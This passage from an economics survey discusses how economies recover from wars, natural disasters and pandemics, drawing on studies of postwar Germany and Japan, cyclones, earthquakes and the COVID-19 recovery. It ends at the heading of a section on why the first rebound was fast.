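Peter Temin emphasised the movement of workers out of farming, which the depression and the war had delayed. In 1939, agriculture still employed about a quarter of the German workforce, much of it on small, unproductive family farms, and output rises when people leave such farms for factories. Other economists stress that European and Japanese firms could adopt technology that American firms already used.

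| Explanation | Countries that should grow fastest | When fast growth should end |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Those that the war pushed furthest below their old path | When output is back on the old path |
| Dissolved interest groups | Those where war and occupation broke up the most organised groups | When new groups have formed |
| Structural change | Those with the most workers still in farming | When few underused farm workers remain |
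| Borrowed technology | Those furthest behind the United States | When they approach the American level |

The reconstruction thesis is the only explanation in which fast growth ends when a country returns to its own earlier path. Under the other three, the country may grow well beyond that path, and part of its fast growth would have been possible without a war.

### What collapsed in Germany

Jánossy's version of the thesis requires a shortage of workplaces, but West German industry came out of the war with a lot of equipment. According to Eichengreen and Ritschl, industrial capacity in mid-1944 was more than a third above its 1936 level, because wartime investment had exceeded the damage from bombing. In 1948 it was still 13 percent above that level. Housing suffered much more than machinery. Gilchrist and Williams estimate that the war and postwar dismantling removed 20 to 25 percent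 of the whole capital stock in both Germany and Japan. Even that loss is far too small to explain a two-thirds fall in output.

Most of the fall came from lower efficiency. Eichengreen and Ritschl calculate that West German TFP fell by 69 percent between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12 percent in Britain. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways. Factories that were still standing could not get coal or materials. Shortages lasted into 1947, when West German coal production was still at 52 percent of its 1938 level. Rolf Krengel, who studied the capital stock of West German industry, estimated that 44 percent of its machinery was idle in late 1948.

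The first years of recovery therefore resembled the rebound from a deep recession more than the slow rebuilding of capital in the Solow model. As supplies resumed, TFP grew by 15 to 20 percent a year between 1946 and 1950. Even then, TFP and output per person were still 30 to 40 percent below their 1941 levels, so the same process could continue in the 1950s.

Moving workers out of farming contributed much less. The share of West German workers outside agriculture rose by 1.1 percent a year in the 1950s, from 78 to 87 percent. Eichengreen and Ritschl assume that farms lost no output when these workers left, which favours Temin's explanation. Even so, the move accounted for at most about 0.7 percentage points of annual GDP growth of nearly 8 percent.

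Eichengreen and Ritschl also repeated Temin's comparison of 15 Western European countries, which relates growth to initial income, the share of workers in farming and the wartime fall in output. Temin had found that the farming share helped explain growth but the wartime fall did not. Eichengreen and Ritschl found that both did in the 1950s, though West Germany still grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the equation predicted. When they measured the fall in output from 1941 to 1946 instead of from 1938 to 1948, this gap shrank to about 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Countries with larger wartime falls also slowed down more after 1970, as the reconstruction thesis predicts.

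Fifteen countries are too few to separate these influences precisely, especially when the result depends on which years define the shock. Still, there is good evidence that wartime disruption mattered, because the growth accounting for Germany and the comparison across countries both suggest that it did.

Olson's explanation fits the German case poorly. Much of the regulation of the 1930s survived the war, including limits on entry into many trades. West Germany soon brought back collective bargaining and workers' representation in company decisions, the main channels of influence for organised groups in the 1920s. Eichengreen and Ritschl conclude that this continuity helped the recovery. They show convincingly that West Germany did not break completely with the past, but their claim that the old institutions made growth faster is harder to establish.

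### Why rebuilding capital does not fit the timing

Replacing lost capital explains only part of the fast postwar growth in Germany and Japan. If it explained all of it, capital per worker would have grown about three times as fast as output per worker, because capital's exponent in the production function is about one third. In both countries, capital grew more slowly than output during the 1950s. Doubling the exponent, to allow for benefits that investment brings to other firms, still leaves more than half of German growth in that decade unexplained.

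The order of events also doesn't match a standard growth model in which households choose how much to save. In that model, investment should jump as soon as peace returns and then decline. Business investment instead started low and rose, from 14 percent of GDP in the 1950s to 17 percent in the 1960s in Germany, and from 19 to 26 percent in Japan. Productivity should also grow fastest when capital per worker does, but in both countries productivity growth peaked first.

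Another difficulty with the standard model is that it keeps employment near its normal level throughout the recovery. West German unemployment, however, exceeded 10 percent in 1950 and did not fall below 2 percent until about 1960, and many Japanese remained underemployed in farming and crafts through the 1950s.

Gilchrist and Williams summarise three earlier studies with similar conclusions. In 1989, Fumio Hayashi showed that Japan's ratio of wealth to income first fell and then rose, whereas it should rise from the start in a country that is only replacing lost capital. Lawrence Christiano found in the same year that, without substantial changes, the model could not explain why Japanese saving and growth were slow to pick up or why the catch-up lasted so long. King and Rebelo objected that the model implies implausibly high early returns. German and Japanese shares did earn high returns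 in the 1950s, at 25 and 28 percent a year after inflation, but shares in six other rich countries averaged 15 percent, so much of the return was not specific to countries that had lost capital.

### Technology embodied in new machines

Gilchrist and Williams also attribute the recovery to investment, but in their model better technology is embodied in new machines, so a firm can use it only by buying them. German and Japanese firms had spent years cut off from American methods. TFP in manufacturing was about half the American level in Germany in 1950 and about a third in Japan in 1955. By 1980, it had reached 80 percent in Germany and 60 percent in Japan.

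The model also assumes that a firm can choose how much to spend on equipment per worker only until it buys a machine, which then needs a fixed number of workers. Economists call this putty-clay capital, because it can take any shape until the firm installs it.

Under this assumption, destroying capital reduces output more. If a war destroys 20 percent of the capital stock in an ordinary Solow model, more people can work with each remaining machine, and output falls by 7 percent. In the putty-clay model, workers without machines have nothing to do, so employment falls by 15 percent and output by 17 percent. Firms then buy many cheap machines to put people back to work, and only later buy more expensive ones that raise output per worker. Capital therefore first falls relative to output and then rises, as it did in both countries.

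Lost capital alone still cannot produce the rapid productivity growth. Gilchrist and Williams tried two ways of adding better technology. When it improved every existing machine at once, TFP jumped immediately and then hardly grew, unlike in Germany and Japan. When it came only with new machines, TFP grew quickly at first and then more slowly. The best match combined a 20 percent shortage of capital with technology that became available gradually, a quarter of it in the first year and three-quarters within five years. In this version, firms postpone some investment because better machines are coming, which helps explain why investment started low.

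The match in timing is evidence for the model, but the total improvement is not a prediction, because Gilchrist and Williams chose the size of the technological gain to reproduce Germany's catch-up with the United States by 1980. They also left out the years before 1950, when restoring coal, power and transport was very important.

The two accounts mostly explain different parts of the recovery. Restarting idle factories can explain growth in the late 1940s and some of the 1950s, but not why both countries kept gaining on the United States after 1960, when they had already regained their prewar position. Those later gains required new technology, much of which had been developed abroad while German and Japanese civilian industry was isolated. The recoveries therefore show how fast a country can catch up after a delay when others have kept advancing, but not what would happen if research stopped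 everywhere.

### Permanent losses in 24 countries

Nakamura and colleagues studied consumption per person in 24 countries since 1890, using data collected by two of them, Robert Barro and José Ursúa. Their statistical model splits each disaster into a permanent fall in potential consumption and a temporary gap that shrinks by about half each year. It estimates when each disaster began and ended, how deep it was, and how much consumption recovered. Most of the 53 disasters it identifies occurred during the two world wars and the Great Depression.

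The average disaster lasted about six years. It lowered consumption by 29 percent at the worst point and by 14 percent permanently, relative to the path consumption would have followed without the disaster. For the median disaster, the figures are 24 and 10 percent. Outcomes vary so widely that there is a real chance consumption will still be more than 50 percent below that path 20 to 25 years after a disaster begins.

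The table shows some results for the Second World War, together with the model's estimates of growth in potential consumption outside disasters.

| Country | Largest shortfall | Permanent loss | Trend growth before 1946 | Trend growth 1946–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 56% | 7% | 0.3% a year | 3.8% a year |
| Netherlands | 55% | 10% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| United Kingdom | 20% | 8% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
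| Italy | 33% | 15% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Germany | 48% | 35% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Japan | 61% | 41% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Taiwan | 65% | 46% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The two miracle economies have some of the largest permanent losses here because the model allows trend growth to change in 1946. It therefore counts the fast growth of the next quarter-century as a new trend rather than a recovery. Germany's 35 percent loss is a shortfall from a counterfactual path that rises by 5.1 percent a year after 1946. Few people would expect Germany to have grown that fast without the war.

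The same estimates lead to a different answer if potential consumption is compared with a continuation of its pre-1946 trend. Germany's loss of 35 percent is a drop of 0.43 in logs, and growth of 5.1 percent instead of 1.4 percent makes up 0.037 a year, so German potential consumption would have passed the old trend in about 1958. Japan's would have passed its old trend in about 1954. By 1972, potential consumption would have been about 70 percent above the old trend in Germany and more than three times the old trend in Japan.

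The German trend before 1946 also includes a permanent loss of 22 percent from the years 1914 to 1932. Adding that loss back moves the date when consumption passed the trend to about 1964, and leaves consumption a third above the pre-1914 path by 1972. These dates are rough, but Germany and Japan both rose well above their old trends on this measure. Recovery toward the old trend therefore explains only part of their growth, though a larger part in Germany than in Japan.

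Nakamura and colleagues also found no general tendency for trend growth to rise after disasters. Growth was high for about 30 years after the Second World War in many countries, but not after the First World War or the Great Depression. A war does not by itself start a long boom, so the high growth after the Second World War should not be attributed to reconstruction alone.

Consumption is also an imperfect guide to output, because a government at war takes food, fuel and labour away from civilians. Part of the rebound in consumption comes when the government gives them back. The temporary part of the fall is therefore probably larger for consumption than for GDP.

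### Bombed cities

Cities can recover more completely than countries. Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied Japanese cities that Allied bombing had damaged to very different degrees, and found that heavily bombed cities largely regained their former size relative to other cities. This suggests that the advantages of a location, such as a harbour or flat land, outlast its buildings. But the study compares Japanese cities with one another, so it does not measure whether Japan as a whole made up its losses. A city can regain its old rank even if the whole country remains much poorer than it would have been without the war.

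### Civil wars

Most wars since 1945 have been civil wars. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) compared civil wars with financial and political crises and found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. This is consistent with people returning to abandoned farms and workshops once there is peace.

However, the loss is larger than they first reported. Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, showed that the way they coded civil wars misrepresented the effect. With the coding corrected, the average civil war lowered output by 18 percent, more than any other crisis in their study. Even after a partial rebound, a country can be much worse off than it would be after a financial crisis.

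The estimated loss also depends on what counts as a civil war. For a conflict lasting four years, the Correlates of War project's list gives a loss of about 18 percent of GDP per person. The Uppsala and Oslo conflict database, which includes conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths a year, gives a loss of about 11 percent, followed by a recovery of 4 to 5 percent.

### The average war since 1870

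In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 60 countries since 1870. They located each war's battles to separate countries where the fighting took place from those that fought only abroad. They compared each country's output in each year after a war began with what its normal growth would have produced.

For a war with casualties equal to 2 percent of the local population, output was nearly 10 percent below trend after four years, about 5 percent below after eight, and back on trend after about 12. The median war in the data lasted two years, so most of this period was peacetime. Countries that fought only on foreign soil lost no output on average, although their military spending rose about as much as in countries where the war was fought. This suggests that the damage came from fighting at home and the disruption it caused, not from diverting resources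 to the military.

Earlier drafts of *The Price of War* reported much larger losses, about 30 percent in the June 2024 draft and 20 percent in the September 2024 draft, which considered only wars between states. The published average also includes civil and colonial wars, which were usually less intense. Casualties averaged 3.5 percent of the population in wars between states and 0.7 percent in the others. A percentage for the cost of war is therefore meaningful only if the severity of the war is also given.

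A full recovery after 12 years seems hard to reconcile with the finding that half of the fall in consumption is permanent. Part of the difference again comes from the counterfactual path. Federle and colleagues measure output against each country's average growth over the whole period, so fast growth after 1945 counts as recovery. Nakamura and colleagues treat much of that growth as a rise in the trend itself. The choice of trend cannot explain the whole difference, because Federle and colleagues find similar losses over the first eight years when they leave out the world wars.

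### Recoveries since 1946

An International Monetary Fund chapter by Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) compares countries that had a conflict on their territory after 1946 with countries at peace. On average, output fell by about 3 percent at the start of a conflict and was about 7 percent lower within five years. The loss remained after a decade.

These percentages are smaller than those for the world wars mainly because most of the conflicts were smaller. The chapter's annex, the IMF's *The Macroeconomics of Conflicts and Recovery* (2026), includes conflicts that began in the United Kingdom in 1971 and the United States in 2001.

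Recovery depended on whether peace lasted. In about 40 percent of cases, fighting resumed within five years, and output did not recover. Where peace held, output rose by 3.9 percent over five years relative to countries that had no conflict, recovering about half of the earlier loss. Balima and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since a stronger economy may also make it easier to keep the peace.

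These countries recovered in almost the opposite way to what the Solow model predicts. Employment grew as soldiers found civilian work and refugees came home, but capital and productivity grew no faster than in countries that had never been at war, even though scarce capital should have attracted investment. In firm-level data, surviving firms also hired more people while their capital remained low, especially if they had trouble borrowing. Exporters and firms with strong finances did better.

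Balima and colleagues attribute the weak investment to fear that fighting will resume and to a lack of finance. In their model, the effect of destroyed capital fades as high returns attract new investment, unless uncertainty keeps investors away. They name Germany, Japan and Vietnam as countries that rebuilt quickly after great destruction. Germany and Japan had well-educated workforces and, from the late 1940s, stable currencies and institutions, which many countries lack after a civil war.

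An earlier study by economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development seems more optimistic about productivity. Naked Capitalism's *The Economic Consequences of War* (2022), a column on that study, reports that total factor productivity (TFP) regained its prewar level about five years after the end of a war, while population and capital remained significantly smaller. The two findings are compatible because regaining the prewar level does not make up for the growth missed in the meantime. If TFP normally grew by 1 percent a year, a country that regained its old level after three years of war and five of peace would still be about 8 percent below its prewar trend.

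## Natural disasters and long-run growth

Earthquakes and storms destroy buildings and equipment, as wars do, but they end within minutes or days and usually leave a country's government in place. Wars and financial crises may have economic causes, but the timing of a natural disaster doesn't depend on the economy, so disasters offer a cleaner test of whether an economy makes up for lost capital. The results still conflict. Most studies of whole countries find lasting losses or no effect, while some studies of smaller areas find gains.

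### Four paths after a disaster

*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) sets out four predictions for how income per person moves after a disaster, relative to its pre-disaster trend. Under "creative destruction", income rises above the trend. Under "build back better", it first falls below the trend and later rises above it. Under "recovery to trend", it falls and later returns to the trend. Under "no recovery", it falls and stays below the trend permanently.

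Creative destruction could happen because people spend to replace what they lost, aid arrives from abroad, and the disruption prompts innovation. Construction often booms for a year or two after a disaster. GDP counts this work as production but does not subtract the buildings the disaster destroyed, so a country can record faster growth while it is poorer than before.

Building back better relies on replacing what was destroyed with newer equipment. If a flood destroys a ten-year-old machine and new machines improve by 2 percent a year, the replacement is 22 percent better. But if the owner would have replaced the machine in five years anyway, the flood only brings the improvement and its cost forward by five years. A lasting gain requires that firms were upgrading too slowly before the disaster and that the benefit of upgrading exceeds the losses from the disaster. *Dynamic Financial Analysis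 (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) summarises a model by Hallegatte and Dumas in which the quality of reconstruction affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

In the Solow model, output returns to trend after a disaster because capital and labour earn more where they are scarce, which draws in money and people. In practice, money usually does arrive, but according to Hsiang and Jina, population inflows are only about as common as outflows or no migration.

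Under the last hypothesis, these forces are too weak to offset the damage. Families who rebuild their homes may also use savings that would otherwise have paid for new machines. Suppose a country's productive capital is worth three years of output, and home repairs divert 5 percent of a year's output from business investment. The capital stock is then 1.7 percent smaller, which lowers output by about 0.6 percent if the exponent on capital in the production function is one third. Diverted investment can therefore add to a loss, but it can't explain a large one unless the diversion continues for years.

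### Countries that often have disasters

Skidmore and Toya's *Do Natural Disasters Promote Long-Run Growth?* (2002), one of the first long-run studies, counted disasters relative to land area in 89 countries between 1960 and 1990. Human capital, productivity and output all grew faster in countries with more frequent climatic disasters, such as storms and floods. Skidmore and Toya suggest that the risk of disaster makes buildings and machines a worse investment, so people invest in education instead.

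This is a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. Storms are most common on certain coasts and at certain latitudes, and location also affects trade, health and farming. The comparison is also about living with a high risk of storms, not about being hit by a particular one. People might study more because they live in a stormy place and still lose income every time a storm hits.

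### Twenty years after a cyclone

Hsiang and Jina compared each country with itself before and after cyclones. They reconstructed the winds of 6,712 storms between 1950 and 2008, calculated the highest wind speed at each place in each year, and averaged it over each country's land area. They then related annual growth in income per person to wind exposure, S, in the same year and each of the previous 20:

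growth(t) = β₀S(t) + β₁S(t−1) + … + β₂₀S(t−20) + country effect + year effect + country trend + error

The sum of the coefficients β₀ to βⱼ is the effect of a storm on the level of income j years later. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the country trend allows each country's growth rate to rise or fall steadily.

The table shows what their estimates imply for an average wind exposure of 19.5 metres per second, which countries in the path of cyclones exceed about one year in ten.

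| Years after the storm | Loss of income, main estimate | Without country trends | With temperature controls and without many small islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 7.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

The main estimate is that such a year sets a country back by 3.7 years of average growth. Growth is only about half a percentage point lower each year, so few people would notice the loss as it accumulated. Hsiang and Jina shuffled the storm records 10,000 times, and fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one.

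There is good evidence of a loss after 15 years, but less evidence that the loss is permanent. When the model omits country trends, about a fifth of the loss disappears over the next five years. Hsiang and Jina reject that model because it fails a basic check, since future storms appear to affect present growth. In the last column, the loss after 20 years is no longer statistically significant, although Hsiang and Jina found similar losses in small island states and other countries when they estimated the two groups separately.

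The output gap is small at first and widens for 15 years, whereas in the Solow model output drops at once and the gap then narrows. The size of the gap is also hard to explain by lost capital alone, because a 7.4 percent fall in output would require the loss of about a fifth of the capital stock. Investment fell by about the same percentage as income, so any surge of rebuilding was too small to show in the national figures.

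Hsiang and Jina also calculated how fast countries would have grown without cyclones. World growth between 1970 and 2008 would have been about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, and cyclones would account for a 6.2-point difference in annual growth between China and the Philippines. Hsiang and Jina urge caution about these figures, which are so large that they cast some doubt on the estimate for a single storm.

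One possible reason is that people in stormy countries adapt. For the same wind speed, the least exposed fifth of countries lost about eight times as much income as the more exposed ones. In *Climate Shocks, Cyclones and Economic Growth*, Bakkensen and Barrage (2025) separate the effect of cyclone risk from that of actual strikes, and estimate how cyclones affect productivity and capital. In an earlier draft, they found that strikes reduced growth but countries at higher risk would otherwise have grown faster. Their best estimate of the overall effect was between these two effects, which helps reconcile Hsiang and Jina's result with Skidmore and Toya's.

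### The deadliest disasters

*Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2013) compared countries hit by a disaster with synthetic controls, which are weighted averages of unaffected countries. It found lasting losses only after extremely large disasters, and traced those losses to two countries where a revolution followed the disaster.

In their 2010 working paper, Cavallo and colleagues ranked disasters by deaths relative to population. The top 1 percent each killed more than 233 people per million. Ten of these happened early enough to study, but only four had the necessary data and a matching synthetic control. Ten years after the disaster, income per person in those four countries had fallen by 10 percent on average, while in the synthetic controls it had risen by 18 percent. Income in the affected countries was therefore about 24 percent lower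 than in the controls.

Two of the four disasters were the 1972 earthquake in Nicaragua and the 1978 earthquake in Iran, and both countries had revolutions in 1979. There was no significant effect in the other two countries. There was also no significant effect in the 18 disasters above the 90th percentile (about 17 deaths per million), or in a larger group with a threshold of about 7 deaths per million, which is close to the death rate of Hurricane Katrina in the United States in 2005.

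This suggests that a change of political system can do far more lasting damage than an earthquake, but two remaining cases are too few to show that the very largest disasters are otherwise harmless. The earthquakes may also have helped cause the revolutions, and therefore part of the later loss, but Cavallo and colleagues could not establish whether they did. The results for less deadly disasters do not necessarily contradict Hsiang and Jina, whose main estimate implies a loss of only about 4 percent ten years after a severe cyclone. A comparison based on 18 disasters could miss a loss of that size.

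### Kobe and American counties

*What Happened to Kobe?* (duPont and Noy, 2015) compared the Japanese city with a synthetic control and found that its economy was still worse off more than a decade after the 1995 earthquake. Kobe had for years been a standard example of quick recovery. *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster* (duPont, Noy and colleagues, 2015) repeated the comparison with three decades of data on 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards. It found that for over 15 years, Kobe's population and especially its average income were lower than they would have been without the earthquake.

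Surrounding areas also suffered losses at first, but duPont and colleagues found that some of them later gained permanently. Some of Kobe's loss may therefore have been activity that moved elsewhere in Japan, which would not reduce national GDP. Kobe's experience differs from that of the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, which largely regained their relative size.

In the United States, the local effect seems to be positive. Roth Tran and Wilson (2025), in *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters*, used nearly four decades of data on counties where a disaster triggered federal aid. Eight years after a disaster, income per person, wages and house prices were higher on average than they would otherwise have been, while employment and population were unchanged. The gains came mainly from hurricanes and tornadoes, and they increased with the damage.

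This is the best recent evidence for building back better, though it has other possible explanations. Poorer residents may have left and richer ones arrived, which would raise average income without making anyone more productive. Much of the money for rebuilding also comes from federal taxpayers and from insurance customers elsewhere. A comparison between counties leaves out their losses, so a county can gain from a disaster that makes the whole country poorer.

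### Reported damage and physical force

Skidmore and Toya took their disasters from EM-DAT, an international database, as did Cavallo and colleagues. An event enters EM-DAT only if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. An earthquake that collapses thousands of houses in a poor country may do little harm where buildings are stronger. Choosing disasters by their damage therefore also selects for countries with weak buildings and poor public services, and these countries may grow slowly for other reasons.

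Arezki, Camara and colleagues (2025), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Earthquakes on Growth*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters in 178 countries between 2012 and 2022. With EM-DAT, each extra point of magnitude lowered growth in the same year by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. With the US Geological Survey's instrument records, which include earthquakes that did no damage, the average effect was close to zero. However, earthquakes above magnitude 6 lowered growth in poorer countries by 1.7 to 1.9 points, with no significant rebound the next year. Parts of the paper's text reverse the two datasets, but its abstract and tables agree on this result.

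Hsiang and Jina used physical data and found large losses, so such data do not always lead to smaller estimates. Their measure averages the wind over a whole country, whereas Arezki and colleagues used the magnitude of the strongest earthquake, which may have struck far from any city. An earlier study by Stephanie Lackner measured how strongly the ground shook and found lasting losses, especially in developing countries.

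### Money for rebuilding

Access to money explains some of the differences between countries. *Understanding the Macroeconomic Effects of Natural Disasters* (Nguyen, Feng and Garcia-Escribano, 2025) finds that in advanced economies, government spending rises in the year of a disaster and offsets the fall in private investment, and output growth hardly changes. Small islands and countries with little room in their budgets suffer larger falls in growth, and the following year's recovery does not fully make up for the decline.

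Outside finance can help an economy recover from a disaster, but it does not guarantee recovery. In *The Macro-Fiscal Impacts of Post-Disaster IMF Financing*, Juarros and Mochizuki (2026) used synthetic controls to study the IMF's emergency loans and found that they sped up the recovery of GDP, which rose by more than the amount lent, but public debt rose too. In Hsiang and Jina's data, foreign aid other than disaster relief rose gradually for two decades after a cyclone, while income stayed below its old trend.

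*The Growth Effects of Natural Disasters* (Nguyen, Raissi and colleagues, 2026), the widest-ranging recent study, uses daily weather records to identify disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2023. Storms, floods, droughts and heatwaves each lowered growth by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on average in the year they struck, and catastrophic floods by up to 3 points. Growth often did not rebound enough to make up the loss, so GDP was still below its earlier trend two years later. The immediate effect of storms and heatwaves has weakened in recent decades, but droughts have become more damaging.

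These national results are evidence against creative destruction and fit the no-recovery path best, but two years is too short to rule out a slow return to trend. In the Solow example with 30 percent of capital destroyed, only about a tenth of the gap closes in two years. The short horizon may also explain why rich countries appear to avoid losses, since government spending can keep GDP up in the year of a disaster without preventing slower growth later. Hsiang and Jina found nearly identical long-run losses in countries above and below the median income.

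## Pandemics and the recovery from COVID-19

Wars and earthquakes destroy buildings and machines, whereas pandemics kill people or keep them from work but leave the capital stock intact. Growth theory therefore predicts that the two kinds of shock have almost opposite effects on wages and on the return on capital, and data going back to the fourteenth century partly support this prediction. COVID-19 killed too small a share of the workforce to test it, but is a better test of how fast output recovers when workers and machines have been idle. The United States, China and the euro area all came within about 1 percent of their pre-pandemic forecast paths in 2021 or 2022, then diverged for reasons that mostly had little to do with the disease.

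### Fewer workers, the same machines

In the Solow model, with capital's exponent at one third, the loss of a tenth of the workforce and the loss of a tenth of the capital stock have these immediate effects:

| Shock | Output | Wages and output per worker | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 10% of workers | −6.8% | +3.6% | −6.8% |
| A war destroys 10% of capital | −3.5% | −3.5% | +7.3% |

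After the pandemic, each remaining worker has more equipment to use, which raises wages. The increase is temporary because investment is too low to maintain that much capital per worker. With the figures used earlier, half of the wage gain disappears in about 13 years. Meanwhile, total output falls from 6.8 percent below its old path to 10 percent below, and stays there unless the population recovers. A deadly pandemic can therefore permanently reduce total output without a lasting loss per person. If a pandemic only keeps people at home, output recovers when they go back to work.

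### Interest rates and wages since the fourteenth century

Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?*, tested the prediction on 19 pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people, from the Black Death to the swine flu of 2009. Their main measure is the natural rate of interest, the return on safe assets, after inflation, at which saving matches investment and prices are stable. Nobody can observe this rate, so they estimated it by smoothing long-term interest rates from six European countries. They then ran a separate regression for each number of years h after a pandemic:

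r(t+h) − r(t−1) = αₕ + βₕ × P(t) + controls for the previous ten years + error

Here r is the natural rate, and P is 1 if a pandemic ended in year t and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βₕ is the difference between the rate h years later and what it would have been without the pandemic. This interpretation is valid if the timing of pandemics is unrelated to the state of the economy, which is more plausible for pandemics than for wars.

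In the full data, the natural rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower 20 years after a pandemic. The table's estimates cover 1495 to 2018 and also control for years in which more than 20,000 soldiers died in European wars. The wage data are for Great Britain and the data on output per person are for England.

| Years later | Natural rate after pandemics | After wars | Wages after pandemics | After wars | Output per person after pandemics | After wars |
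|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 points | +0.2 points | +3.1% | −0.8% | +1.6% | −1.0% |
| 20 | −1.3 | +0.6 | +7.2% | −0.1% | +5.1% | −0.9% |
| 30 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +7.7% | +3.4% | +4.3% | +0.5% |
| 40 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +8.3% | +5.8% | +8.0% | +1.4% |

The contrast in interest rates is statistically clear at 20 and 30 years. For wages and output per person, it is significant only at 20 years, at about the 5 percent level. The first version of the paper, *Longer-run Economic Consequences of Pandemics* (2020), used wage data from several European countries and found a smaller wage gain, which peaked at about 5 percent after three decades.

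The effects go in the direction the model predicts, but their size and timing do not match it. If capital is worth three years of output, it earns about 11 percent a year before depreciation. For that return to fall by 1.5 percentage points, about a fifth of the workforce would have to die. The Black Death was that severe, cutting England's labour supply by 25 to 40 percent, but most of the other pandemics were far milder, and Jordà and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. The model also predicts that wages jump immediately and then fall back, whereas British wages kept rising for 40 years. Smoothing the data makes sudden changes appear later, but probably not by decades.

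Jordà and colleagues mention a second possible cause, which fits the timing better. Frightened or impoverished survivors may save more, which lowers interest rates and gradually raises wages as capital accumulates. Land may also matter, because farm workers depend heavily on it and it does not wear out, so survivors have more land per worker until the population grows back. The data cannot separate these causes.

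### Limits of the historical evidence

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 is closer to modern conditions than the plague. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, by Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng (2020), uses annual deaths from influenza and from the First World War to separate their economic effects. The influenza killed about 2 percent of the world's population. The paper estimates that it lowered GDP per person by about 6 percent and consumption by about 8 percent in the typical country. Labour scarcity alone would have raised output per worker by about 0.7 percent, so sickness and disruption must have far outweighed this effect. The estimates do not measure how much of the loss lasted.

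Plague-era results are a poor guide to COVID-19. By the end of November 2020, the disease had killed about 1.5 million people by the official count, or 0.02 percent of the world's population. Even many times that number of deaths would not have made labour scarce. Jordà and colleagues add that most of the dead were elderly, so few were still working, and that heavy government borrowing would push interest rates up. Their method is also crude in that it counts every pandemic equally, whether it killed 100,000 people or 100 million, because estimates of deaths in some past pandemics differ by a factor of five or ten.

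The high interest rates since COVID-19 do not contradict the historical pattern, in which the natural rate had hardly changed ten years after a pandemic.

### The fall and the first rebound

World output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). Output fell by 2.1 percent in the United States, 6.0 percent in the euro area and 10.0 percent in the United Kingdom, while China's grew by 2.3 percent. In 2021, output grew by more than 6 percent in the United States and the euro area and by 8.5 percent in the United Kingdom. American unemployment rose from 3.5 percent to nearly 15 percent in two months and was back at 3.5 percent by mid-2022. After the 2007–09 recession, unemployment took more than seven years to fall from its peak to its pre-recession low.

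Forecasters had expected a slower recovery. The IMF's October 2020 *World Economic Outlook* estimated that the world would lose $28 trillion of output by 2025, compared with pre-pandemic projections. By April 2021 the IMF was more optimistic and expected world output in 2024 to be about 3 percent below those projections, a smaller loss than after the 2008 financial crisis.

That second forecast was nearly right for the world overall. If world output had grown by 3.5 percent a year from 2019, roughly what forecasters expected before the pandemic, it would have been 19 percent above its 2019 level by 2024. It was 15 percent above, a shortfall of about 3 percent. But some of that shortfall came from later shocks that forecasters could not have included in 2021, so the pandemic's own lasting effect was probably smaller than forecast. The IMF's *Policy Uncertainty Tests Global Resilience* (2025)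 likewise concludes that the lasting damage was generally less than people first thought.

### Output against the pre-pandemic forecast

A chart by the data graphics site Voronoi shows American output in 2025 at 4 points above its pre-pandemic path, the euro area's at 2.8 points below and China's at 7.4 points below. These figures appear to be percentages of each economy's 2019 output. The IMF chart behind them gives the gaps as percentages of the path: 3.6 percent above for the United States, 2.5 percent below for the euro area and 5.3 percent below for China. The two measures differ most for China because its path had risen by almost 40 percent since 2019.

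Those gaps relied on growth forecasts for 2025, and all three economies then grew faster than the IMF had expected, so the table updates the comparison. The 2020 figures are the IMF's. The others combine its later growth figures with a path that rises each year by the average rate its gaps imply, which is 1.7 percent for the United States, 1.4 percent for the euro area and 5.7 percent for China. The 2026 figures use growth of 2.3 percent in the United States and 1.1 percent in the euro area, from China Daily's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026), and the July forecast of 4.6 percent for China, from Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year*.

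| Output relative to the pre-pandemic path | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −4.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% | +2.4% | +3.5% | +3.9% | +4.5% |
| Euro area | −7.2% | −2.7% | −0.5% | −1.5% | −1.9% | −1.9% | −2.2% |
| China | −3.5% | −0.5% | −2.9% | −3.2% | −3.8% | −4.4% | −5.4% |

The calculated gaps could easily be off by half a percentage point, but the timing is clear. American and Chinese output was close to the path by 2021, and the euro area's by 2022. Most of the present gaps opened after that.

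China's percentage gap is more than twice the euro area's, but its lag is shorter because its path rises faster, by 5.7 percent a year. China is about one year behind its path, and the euro area is about 1.6 years behind.

Recoveries elsewhere varied widely. In emerging and developing economies other than China and Brazil, output was 7.1 percent below the path in 2020, and in April 2025 the IMF still expected a gap of 6.2 percent for 2025. Brazil and the remaining advanced economies made up most of their losses, going from more than 5 percent below the path to about 1 percent below.

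### Why the first rebound was fast

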